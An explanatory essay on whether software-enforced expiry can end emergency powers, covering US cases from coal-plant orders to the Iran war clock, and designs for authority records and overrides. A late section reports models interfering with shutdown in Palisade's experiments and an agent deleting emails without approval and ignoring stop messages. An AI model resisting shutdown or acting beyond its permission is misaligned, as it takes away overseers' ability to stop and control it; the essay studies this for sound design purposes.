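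The House has already passed a resolution of approval, and the Senate passes it at 10 p.m. on day 30. News sites report that the emergency will continue. But the president has not signed the resolution, so it is not yet law and the record does not change. The lease issued at 11:30 p.m. ends at 11:59. The gate rejects an order that arrives 30 seconds later, although the power legally has half a minute left. The design ends the lease a minute early so that a clock error cannot let the agency act after its deadline.

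On day 31 the gate blocks every new requisition. The agent's wind-down permissions still work, so the insulin in the warehouses stays cold. The agent suspends collection from the four owners and asks the agency's lawyers whether the orders are still valid. The other 36 orders also go on the list for review, and patients keep their ventilators during the review.

At 2 a.m. an official forwards the agent a news story about the Senate vote and tells it to start again. Even if the agent accepts the story as proof, the gate blocks the order. An hour later the official asks the agent to email suppliers and demand "voluntary" deliveries. The gate does not cover email, so only the model's training can prevent the agent from sending the demands.

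The president signs the resolution at 9 a.m., and it restores the power from that moment. Officials update the record, the gate receives new leases and the agency resumes work. For nine hours, the agency had no power to requisition anything. A hospital that ran out of ventilators during the night would have had to borrow or buy them, unless someone had the authority to override the gate.

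## Do deadlines end emergency powers in practice?

The medical requisition example assumed that a power ends if nobody renews it. Recent American cases suggest that whether it does depends mostly on who can renew it. The Energy Department can extend its own 90-day emergency orders, and it has used them for a year and a half to keep a Michigan coal plant from closing. Two recent powers that only Congress could extend ended on the day the law set, although the president had a replacement for one of them ready at the same minute. Congress let a major surveillance law lapse in June 2026, but the surveillance continues under a court approval that outlasts the law.

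### Orders that the executive renews itself

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of fuel. Outside emergencies, the states decide which plants open and close. *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that an order that may conflict with an environmental law must expire within 90 days, but the department may renew it. Section 202(c) doesn't limit the number of renewals.

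Consumers Energy had planned for years to close J.H. Campbell, an aging coal plant in western Michigan, at the end of May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that new sources would more than replace the plant's output. About a week before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available. The grid operator had not asked for the order, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*.

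The Department of Energy has replaced each emergency order for the plant with a new one as it ran out. The seventh, listed in the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), was issued on 13 November and runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027. By that date the plant will have spent about 630 days under orders that may each last no more than 90 days.

The department has used the same method elsewhere. In mid-2025 it stopped two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania from closing, and at the start of 2026 it did the same for units at four more plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, Utility Dive reports. By April 2026 the orders had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity.

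Estimates of what the Campbell orders have cost differ widely. In May 2026 a lawyer for Consumers Energy told a federal appeals court that the net cost had been $43 million, according to Inside Climate News, while the challengers estimated much more. By November the company said it had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Environmental groups put the cost at more than $600,000 a day. That comes to about $320 million over the roughly 530 days since the planned closure, close to the company's total. The May figure is much lower, presumably because it subtracts what the plant earned by selling electricity.

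A plant can cost money under these orders without producing any power. Canary Media reports that the Centralia plant in Washington state sat idle for months after its order while its owner sought tens of millions of dollars in reimbursement.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order and won on 11 September 2026. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) holds that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm from short supply that requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. The court described the power as a last resort. It wrote that until 2025 the federal government had used the power for short crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather.

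The order that the court set aside had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the ruling, and the department had issued five more by then. After the ruling, the department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued a seventh order. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) treats this as defiance. The legal position is less clear, because an appeals court's judgment does not normally take effect while a request for rehearing is pending, and the later orders are separate documents. Either way, the short deadline has worked against the challengers, because each order expires long before a court can rule on it and they then have to challenge its replacement.

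The deadline has some value because the department must sign a fresh order and give reasons every 90 days, which gives a court something to review. A yearly renewal under the National Emergencies Act requires even less. Diamond points out that Trump extended his national energy emergency in January 2026 without adding any explanation.

### Thirty days in charge of Washington's police

Congress wrote a much stricter limit into the 1973 law that gives Washington, D.C. its own local government. Under section 740, a president who finds that an emergency exists can require the mayor to provide the city's police for federal purposes for up to 48 hours. The president can extend this to 30 days by notifying the relevant committees of Congress. Keeping the police beyond 30 days requires a joint resolution.

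No president had used section 740 of the District of Columbia Home Rule Act before 11 August 2025, when Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington. Congress passed no resolution to extend federal control of the city's police, which ended on 10 September. Republicans held both chambers, but section 740 has no fast track for extensions, so Senate Democrats could have filibustered one.

When the deadline passed, Mayor Muriel Bowser regained control of the city's police department, but much of the federal operation continued and most of the other officers stayed on the streets. National Guard troops remained because their deployment rested on other laws, and federal agents did not need section 740 to make arrests under federal law. Bowser had also signed an order on 2 September, with no end date, for the city to keep coordinating with federal forces.

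Five days after the expiry, Trump threatened to declare a national emergency and take control again, because Bowser had said city police would not help with immigration enforcement. He did not do so that autumn. If he had tried, a court might have had to decide whether a president can start a second 30-day period on much the same facts.

### One hundred and fifty days of tariffs

After the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA did not authorize tariffs, Trump turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. These tariffs can last at most 150 days unless Congress extends them. His 10 percent worldwide tariff took effect on 24 February.

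Congress was reluctant to grant an extension because the November elections were approaching and voters were angry about the cost of living, Wiseman (2026) explained a week before the deadline in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*. Trade lawyers already expected the administration to switch to section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs on countries that the government finds have engaged in unfair trade practices.

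The section 122 tariffs expired on schedule at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July. New section 301 tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent took effect at the same time on imports from 60 trading partners, which supply 99 percent of US imports. The stated reason was that these partners had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles trade, called this justification "too convenient to be taken seriously" (Wiseman and Anderson, 2026, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*).

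An importer buying from a country with a 10 percent rate faced the same headline rate on 23 July and 24 July. But the change of statute had some effect. Section 301 requires an investigation and a finding about each country's conduct, and the administration had to propose its tariffs about a month before imposing them. During that month some countries tightened their rules on forced labor and received lower rates. A senior official said India's rate fell from 12.5 to 10 percent. Goods that qualified under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada were exempt.

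The switch also made the tariffs harder to end. Section 301 tariffs normally run for four years, and domestic companies that benefit can ask for an extension. Congress had set a 150-day limit on acting without its approval, and the administration used that time to prepare tariffs that could last almost ten times as long.

### A surveillance law that lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, though not an emergency power, shows what happens when Congress must renew a power that the executive considers essential. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies target hundreds of thousands of people each year, and the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the information (Michigan Public, 2026).

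Congress created section 702 in 2008 and has always given it an end date. In April 2024 it renewed the law early in the morning after it expired. Two years later it extended the law by ten days (Guariglia, Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Keep Pushing*, 2026), and then until 12 June. Some members were holding out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in the collected data. Democrats then turned against an extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The House rejected an extension on 11 June and left for a recess, and the law lapsed the next day.

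The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains why surveillance under Section 702 continued after Congress let the law lapse. Each year a special court reviews the government's procedures and can approve surveillance for up to 12 months. A transition clause keeps any approval in effect until its own expiry date, even after the law lapses. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, so surveillance can continue until March 2027.

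The clause also keeps in force the directives that require phone and internet companies to help, along with the companies' protection from lawsuits. Some commentators predicted that companies might stop cooperating. If one did, the government could ask the court to compel it. The court enforced a similar directive in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law with a similar clause had expired. Defense One (2026) raised the harder question of whether agencies may add new targets under an approval that predates the lapse.

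After March 2027, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. On 6 June, before the law lapsed, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In November, some senior Democrats wanted to restore the program before the new Congress met, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) identifies the annual defense bill as the intended vehicle.

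The lapse has so far done the government little harm, which may explain why Congress allowed it. Members could vote no in June knowing that collection would not stop for nine months. A transition clause lowers the risk of an accidental shutdown, but it also removes much of the pressure a deadline is supposed to create.

### Limits on state governors

The Covid-19 pandemic produced similar disputes in the states, some of which then changed who could extend an emergency.

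In Michigan, a 1976 law required the legislature's approval for an emergency longer than 28 days. On 30 April 2020 the legislature refused to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's Covid emergency any further. She ended it that day and declared two new ones, one under the same law and one under a 1945 law with no time limit. In October the state supreme court held that the 1976 law had given her no emergency powers after 30 April and, by four votes to three, that the 1945 law was unconstitutional. Three days later the state health department reimposed many of the same restrictions under the public health code.

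Pennsylvania comes closest to a before-and-after test. Governor Tom Wolf declared an emergency over opioid deaths in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days on his own authority. When the legislature voted in 2020 to end his separate Covid emergency, the state supreme court held that the resolution had to go to him for signature or veto, much as *Chadha* requires for Congress. In May 2021, voters amended the state constitution so that emergencies expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature can end one without the governor's signature. The legislature ended the Covid emergency in June. The opioid emergency, which the governor had renewed for more than three years, ended in August, when it first needed the legislature's approval.

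Kentucky's legislature adopted a 30-day limit in early 2021, over the governor's veto. Litigation delayed the limit until August. In a September special session, the legislature extended the Covid emergency into January 2022 but ended the statewide mask requirement in schools. A legislature that must approve an extension can evidently choose which measures to keep.

All three states had Democratic governors and Republican legislatures. These cases show that an approval rule can end or limit an emergency when the opposing party controls the legislature. None of them tests what happens when one party controls both branches, which is when Canaparo expects approval rules to fail.

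### What researchers have found

*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) bases its case for end dates on three examples. Two are the 2001 law that authorized military force after the September 11 attacks and the 2002 law that authorized it against Iraq, neither of which had an end date. The third is section 702. Lauenroth argues that permanent authority lets Congress avoid hard votes and lets presidents stretch old laws to cover new conflicts. Like the supporters of short deadlines, he wants a power to end if Congress does nothing. He also argues that an end date gives the executive a reason to explain how it has used the power. He does not expect end dates to make courts less deferential on national security.

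The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only three laws, and we can't know what Congress would have done if the two military authorizations had expired. The 2026 lapse, which came after he wrote, partly supports him. Members argued over warrants, as he would expect, but the final vote also depended on a dispute about who should lead the intelligence agencies.

The USA PATRIOT Act is less encouraging for supporters of end dates. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until March 2020, when the two chambers and the president could not agree on a bill. Those two then expired for good, more than 18 years after the act became law, but agencies could go on using them in investigations that had already begun.

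Deadlines seem to hold more easily when a government has little use for the power. After Brexit, British ministers received a broad power to replace laws inherited from the European Union without an Act of Parliament, until 23 June 2026. Shortly before that date, Eccles and Chen found in *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* that ministers had used the power only 29 times, although 4,351 of the 6,925 inherited laws remained unchanged. An earlier version of the bill that created the power would have made the inherited laws themselves expire, but Parliament removed that clause.

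Cross-national studies cover far more cases but provide less evidence about time limits. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' emergency constitutions with what happened after natural disasters. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. After disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this second result, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Neither finding isolates the effect of an expiry date.

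In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. Part of this gap may arise because governments declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble. The finding is a reason to keep emergencies short, but it doesn't show whether deadlines shorten them.

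### Three ways round a deadline

Officials in these cases got around deadlines by renewing the power, declaring a new emergency on the same facts, or switching to another statute. The table gives the likely result if a machine had enforced expiry.

| Power | Who could extend it | What happened at the deadline | Would a machine have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell plant orders | Energy Department | Six renewals | No |
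| Washington police | Congress | Federal control ended | No, it ended anyway |
| Section 122 tariffs | Congress | Ended, and section 301 tariffs began | No |
| Section 702 surveillance | Congress | Law lapsed, but court approval continues | Not before March 2027 |
| Michigan Covid emergency | Legislature | Governor declared it again under two laws | Possibly, depending on who kept the record |
| Pennsylvania opioid emergency | Governor, then legislature from 2021 | Ended at the first deadline that needed a vote | No, it ended anyway |

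Machine-enforced expiry cannot stop routine renewal. The Energy Department signed its seventh Campbell order two days before it took effect, so an authority record would have shown one order after another with no gap. Enforcement would matter only if the department missed a date, and even then Consumers Energy would be free to close the plant without software. Changing the outcome would require a different law, such as one that capped the number of renewals or gave the decision to someone else.

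A new declaration is harder to classify. Whitmer's new emergency under the 1976 law had the same subject as the one the legislature had just refused to extend. If her own office had kept the authority record, it would have entered a new emergency with a new date, and the machine would have accepted it. If the legislature had kept the record, the entry under that law would have ended on 30 April, five months before the court ruled that her authority under it had ended then. But many of her orders could have continued under the 1945 law, which would still have had its own entry because no court had yet struck it down.

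Software could help enforce the ARTICLE ONE Act's ban on redeclaring an emergency that Congress has refused to approve. It could flag a new declaration that names the same powers and places as one that just expired, and hold the new permissions until a person reviews them. But it could not reliably determine whether the circumstances were the same. In Washington, for example, the president might have based a second police emergency on the mayor's refusal to help immigration officers rather than on the crime rate.

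This gap matters because new declarations have become common. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in the first year of his second term as any predecessor did in four or eight years. The count covers only executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so it includes some follow-up orders and omits emergency actions by agencies, such as those that kept coal plants open.

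A machine would expose switching to another statute more clearly than the other methods. Customs officials already collect special tariffs through software, and each tariff has its own code in the published schedule. A system tied to section 122 would have stopped charging that duty at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July. It would have begun charging importers the section 301 duty at the same moment, because the new tariffs had their own entry in the schedule.

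The length of the deadline mattered more here than how it was enforced. The administration needed months to prepare the section 301 tariffs, and 150 days gave it enough time. A 30-day limit would probably have left a gap in which importers paid no duty and Congress could consider whether it wanted one. Lawmakers who expect an administration to switch to another legal authority could therefore set the first deadline shorter than the time needed to prepare the most likely substitute.

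Officials did not openly keep using a power that everyone agreed had ended in any of these cases, though that is the abuse machine-enforced expiry would most directly prevent. The abuse may be rare, or it may go unnoticed in less prominent cases. Lawyers and reporters were watching the expiry date in these disputes, but a payment filter that kept running for a week after a minor sanctions program lapsed would be unlikely to make the news.

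Section 702 shows that a machine could also stop a lawful program by mistake. A system that read only the date in the statute would have shut down the surveillance on 12 June 2026, nine months too early. The correct date is in a classified court order, so a public authority record could not have cited it. But if Congress has not acted by March 2027, the agencies will have to stop a very large automated program on a fixed day, and outsiders will have little ability to check that they have.

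## Can a machine tell that authority has lapsed, and who can override it?

Surveillance under section 702 must stop on a date given in a secret court order. More often the date is public, but officials disagree about whether the time limit is running, what counts as a day, or whether a court ruling has taken effect. Software can compare dates but cannot settle these disagreements. Someone has to enter the answers in the authority record, and whoever does so gains much of the power that machine-enforced expiry was meant to take from officials.

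### Days that do not count

In March 2025 House Democrats were about to use the National Emergencies Act's 15-day committee deadline to force votes on the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, responded by adding a clause to the rule for an unrelated spending bill. Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025) explains that, under the clause, no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions ending the three emergencies declared on 1 February. A resolution introduced on 1 April would normally have had to leave committee by 16 April, but with the clause in force the committee would still have had all 15 days left in December.

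In April the House did the same for the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs. Under the text in the Congressional Record, each day from 9 April through 30 September "shall not constitute a calendar day". A later rule repeated the device and passed by 213 votes to 211, according to Reason. Democrats on the House Rules Committee also tried to strike the first two clauses as if the House had never adopted them, but their motion failed by eight votes to two (*Vote No. 62*). If the House had adopted a rule that included this change, months of uncounted days would have counted, and some committee deadlines could have moved to dates already past.

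Both parties have used such tactics. Democrats waived the fast track twice in 2021 to protect the Covid-19 emergency, and Republicans waived a similar one in 2018 to avoid a vote on the war in Yemen. In February 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend the tariff block until 31 July, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that several Republicans balked. The House voted on the Canada tariffs soon afterwards.

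None of these clauses changed when the emergencies would expire. The House had redefined a day for its own timetable, while the anniversary in the Act kept its ordinary meaning. Software that applied the House's definition everywhere would never have registered the anniversary, but ignoring the definition would have made it list a vote as overdue before the House's rules required one. An authority record would therefore have to state which rule governs each count of days. This is easier if a statute sets the expiry date in calendar days, as in the ARTICLE ONE Act, because one chamber cannot amend a statute by itself.

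### A clock that may not be running

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities would be hard to automate because the statute does not define "hostilities", and presidents of both parties have argued that particular operations did not involve any. The deadline itself is easy to calculate. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours, and the 60 days run from the date of the report or the date it was due, whichever is earlier. According to *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026), the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and Donald Trump reported it on 2 March, so the deadline was 1 May.

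The best-known example is the air campaign in Libya. Barack Obama reported it to Congress on 21 March 2011, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May, but American aircraft kept flying. That June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the kind of force used were all limited. Lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon reportedly disagreed, and Obama sided with Koh. If an authority record had existed, whether it showed the authority as lapsed could have depended on which department kept it.

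The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its Caribbean strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said that most of the strikes used drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. By this reasoning, a war fought entirely by remote control might never trigger the time limit.

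A sensor could confirm that a gun had fired, but it could not determine whether a blockade counts as hostilities, a question that arose in the Iran war. The administration conceded that there had been hostilities, but Trump wrote to Congress on 1 May that they had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had suggested that a ceasefire could "pause or stop" the War Powers Resolution's clock, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Yet the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April American forces fired on a ship, disabled its engine and boarded it. In a discussion summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, argued that the clock had never stopped.

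American forces struck Iran again on 7 July. Trump's notice to Congress, dated 10 July, opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). The table shows the date software would calculate under each reading, excluding the 30-day extension the law allows for a safe withdrawal.

| Reading of the law | End of the 60 days |
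|---|---|
| The clock started with the March report and never stopped | 1 May |
| The ceasefire paused the clock, and the July strikes restarted it | 31 July |
| The ceasefire ended the first clock, and the July strikes started another | 7 September |
| The operation does not involve hostilities | None |

The arithmetic is simple in each row, but the choice of row moves the deadline by up to four months or removes it. The readings in the last three rows all favor the president. On 24 September, after all three dates had passed, an Iranian-American group sued Trump over the war (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*).

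Congress also tried to end the war directly. In June both chambers passed *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), which "directs the President to remove United States Armed Forces from hostilities" against Iran. The Senate vote was 50 to 48. The War Powers Resolution provides for such concurrent resolutions, but *Chadha* implies that they cannot bind the president. A day later the Senate rejected a joint resolution that could have become binding, as Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) recounts. Software would have treated the June vote as an order to stop if it followed the text of the statute, but probably not if it took account of *Chadha*.

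Recent laws have this problem too. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 spending act that requires two committees to approve certain charges, although a committee veto is also invalid under *Chadha*. A machine therefore cannot treat every provision in the statute book as enforceable.

A machine also cannot rely on court decisions about the 60-day limit, because judges have dismissed earlier lawsuits over it without deciding what "hostilities" means. Anderson thinks a ruling is more likely now, partly because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that courts should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. Service members sent into the conflict would probably have the best chance of getting a hearing.

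Clearer drafting would make it easier to tell when authority has lapsed. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* supports two bills that would define "hostilities", shorten the limit to 20 days and automatically cut off money for unauthorized operations. Payment software could enforce a funding cut-off more safely than weapons could enforce a withdrawal. Someone would still have to decide whether an operation met the new definition, but officials would have less room to argue.

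### A customs system and the tariff rulings

Court rulings pose a different problem because they may not take effect immediately. On 28 May 2025 the US Court of International Trade ruled that IEEPA did not authorize Trump's tariffs. It barred the government from collecting them and gave officials 10 days to carry out the order. The next day an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered whether to grant a longer stay. That same day, a district judge in Washington ruled against the tariffs in a separate case, but his order protected only two toy companies and he delayed it for 14 days.

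The appeals court extended its stay on 10 June. On 29 August it agreed by seven votes to four that the tariffs were unlawful, but delayed the decision's effect so that the government could appeal to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three.

Suppose an AI system had been collecting the duties throughout. Under one rule, it would stop at the first ruling against the tariffs and restart only if a higher court reversed that ruling. Under another, it would keep collecting until a final ruling. Under a third, it would stop whenever a court ruled against the tariffs and ask the agency's lawyers what to do.

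| Date | Obey the first ruling | Obey only final rulings | Pause and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Stops | Collects | Stops billing and asks |
| 29 May 2025 | Remains stopped | Collects | Resumes on the lawyers' advice |
| 29 August 2025 | Remains stopped | Collects | Stops billing, asks and resumes |
| 20 February 2026 | Remains stopped | Stops | Stops billing, and the lawyers confirm |

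The system that stopped at the first ruling would have produced the correct legal result nine months early, and importers would have kept most of the well over $100 billion that the government collected. But the system would also have stopped before the trade court required it to, and it would not have resumed when a higher court stayed the ruling. If every government system followed this rule, one mistaken judge could shut down any program until the appeal was over.

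Waiting for a final ruling happened to be lawful in this case because a stay or a delay was always in place. Without one, the system would have violated a binding court order. "Final" also needs a definition, because the Supreme Court normally sends its formal judgment to a lower federal court 32 days after a decision. A system that waited for this document could have kept charging importers into late March.

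The effect of pausing depends on what the system pauses. If it held goods at the port, food could spoil while lawyers read the ruling. If it released the goods and recorded the duty as unpaid, the agency could bill the importer later, and a short pause would do little harm. The outcome also depends on who decides whether the system should resume. The agency's lawyers worked for the administration that was defending the tariffs, so they would almost certainly have told the system to resume.

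A customs lawyer would obey whichever order was in force that day, for the importers it covered, rather than follow any of these rules. For software to do the same, each court order in the authority record would need a start date, a list of the parties it protects and a note of any stay. A system with this information would have collected the duties lawfully until February, although the president never had the power to impose them. It could at least have marked each payment as disputed, which would have helped with refunds.

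Customs officials did not switch off the tariff codes in their software until 24 February, four days after the Supreme Court's ruling.

### Automatic expiry in working systems

Some computer systems already use permissions that expire automatically. One is Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency and earns rewards on it. A bug could drain the pool before the holders of Lido's voting tokens could agree on a response, so any three members of a six-member committee can freeze withdrawals immediately with an emergency tool called GateSeal. In the version Lido introduced in 2023, the freeze lasted six days. The frozen program stores the time when it may resume and checks it against the blockchain's clock whenever someone tries to use the program, so nobody has to switch it back on.

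GateSeal works like a short deadline with an approval rule. A small committee can impose a freeze for several days on its own, but only a vote of the token holders can extend it. Each GateSeal works once, so the committee cannot reuse it to start a second freeze when the first ends. An unused GateSeal expires after about a year, though the token holders have routinely voted to replace it. GateSeal is much simpler to program than a customs system would be, because the blockchain already records the two facts that matter, the time and the number of signatures.

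Security certificates offer much more experience. A website uses a certificate to prove its identity, and browsers reject it or warn users once it expires. The issuer can also cancel a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably check for cancellations, which is one reason the industry has been making certificates expire sooner. The maximum life of a public website's certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, already offers certificates that last about six days.

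In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain for most of a day, though nobody had decided to end the service. During the US government shutdown the following month, the internet security company Netcraft found that more than 80 certificates on federal websites had expired while many government staff were on unpaid leave. Visitors could click past the warning on some of these sites, but stricter settings on others blocked them. An authority record that relied on federal staff to enter renewals could fail in the same way, perhaps during a real emergency.

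Expiry can also shut off a safeguard that should keep running. Before the 2017 theft of personal data from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, a certificate expired on a device that inspected network traffic. The device let encrypted traffic through uninspected, and attackers copied data for 76 days. Staff noticed the theft soon after they installed a new certificate. Engineers therefore have to decide what each part of a system does when its permission runs out. A program that seizes goods should stop, but the log that records its actions should keep running.

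OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If a government system could do this, a court ruling or presidential proclamation terminating emergency authority could take effect almost at once. Someone would still have to send the order, so leases would remain useful. OpenAI also controls the computers its jobs run on, whereas a government's AI agents might be spread across many agencies and contractors.

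### How models apply law and respond to a stop

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models are better at applying a clear legal rule than at deciding what a vague word means. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a fictional car accident case that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The outcome depended on which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 percent for the judges, though sympathy or a sense of fairness may have influenced some of them. Consistency like GPT-5's would suit a model that had to apply a fixed expiry date.

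In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), law professor Jonathan Choi tested how models interpret the ordinary meaning of words and found that their answers changed substantially with the phrasing of the question. An official who wanted a model to answer that a blockade was not "hostilities" could keep rewording the question until it did. Newer models may be more consistent, but consistency would not make a model the right body to settle a dispute between Congress and the president.

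Other experiments tested whether models accept a loss of permission. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave 13 models simple tasks and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Its *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 100,000 trials. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task, and in one condition interference occurred in 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions and is where a government agency would probably put its rules about expiry.

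Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this behavior came from conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the interference disappeared in their tests. Palisade also found that wording mattered a great deal, but some of the models it tested still interfered despite clearer instructions. An agency should therefore instruct the system that expiry takes priority over unfinished work, but should not rely on that instruction alone.

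A model can also lose track of a limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent began deleting them without approval and continued after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end the program. She attributed the failure to the agent condensing its earlier conversation to save space, which had dropped her instruction. A gate outside the model would still have required her approval after the instruction was dropped.

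### Who keeps the authority record

The executive branch could start an authority record most easily. The Office of the Federal Register, part of the National Archives, already publishes presidential notices and numbers new laws. However, the president can dismiss the archivist, as Trump did in February 2025. An administration that considered the War Powers clock paused could have the office record it as paused, and every connected system would continue without anyone having to hack the record or forge a document.

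Congress has a stronger interest in recording expiry accurately, but the Constitution limits what it can control. The Congressional Research Service reviews two cases that suggest where the limits lie. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the power to order budget cuts to an official whom Congress could remove. In 1991, the Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions of the authority running Washington's airports. Congress could probably publish an official record of its own votes, but probably could not have one of its officers shut down an executive agency's software.

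Courts are more independent, but they act only when someone brings a case. Federal judges also do not give advisory opinions, and certifying every emergency renewal in advance might count as giving them.

Several institutions could share control by each holding a digital key. Suppose there are *n* keys and any *k* of them can renew a power. Anyone forging a renewal must misuse *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders can block a genuine one by refusing to sign. If there were three keys and all three had to sign, any one institution could end an emergency that the law still allowed. If one signature were enough, any one institution could extend an emergency indefinitely. If two were required, it would take two institutions to forge a renewal or wrongfully block one.

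This arithmetic leaves out a legal problem. A keyholder who can refuse to sign has a veto that the Constitution may not permit. It would be safer for each institution to certify only its own actions. The clerks of the House and Senate would sign the results of votes, the White House would sign the president's decisions, and courts would sign their orders and stays. Software would then work out which powers were in force. In the medical requisition example, the software would have found no presidential signature and stopped at midnight. But no institution's signature could settle whether a blockade counts as hostilities, so that entry would remain in dispute until Congress or a court resolved it.

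Attackers could still steal a key. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran, and browsers accepted it because it carried a genuine DigiNotar signature. Certificate issuers now enter new certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they did not request. An authority record could be kept in a similar public log that allowed additions but no deletions. A false renewal might still work for a few hours, but journalists, opposition lawmakers and affected companies could see it. Secret powers would lack this protection because their renewals could not be published.

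### Who can override a stop

An override is the power to keep a system acting after its authority record shows that it must stop. Agencies would want one because the record could be wrong. A clerk might enter the wrong year, or an attacker might delete a lawful renewal during an epidemic. But an official could also use the override to keep exercising a power that had actually expired.

| Who holds the override | If the stop was a mistake | If the stop was correct |
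|---|---|---|
| President or agency | Can restart the system in minutes | Can ignore the expiry |
| Congress | May be in recess or divided | The president's party may restart the system without passing a law |
| Judge on call | Can probably act within hours | May defer to the government after hearing only its side |
| Any two of the three | Slower, but one absence does not block a restart | Misuse requires two institutions to cooperate |

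Who should hold the override depends on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. If a customs system stops for a day, the agency can bill importers later, but patients may die if a system that sends ventilators to hospitals stops for that long. An agency head could hold the override for a short list of life-saving tasks, while other tasks would stay stopped until a judge allowed them to resume.

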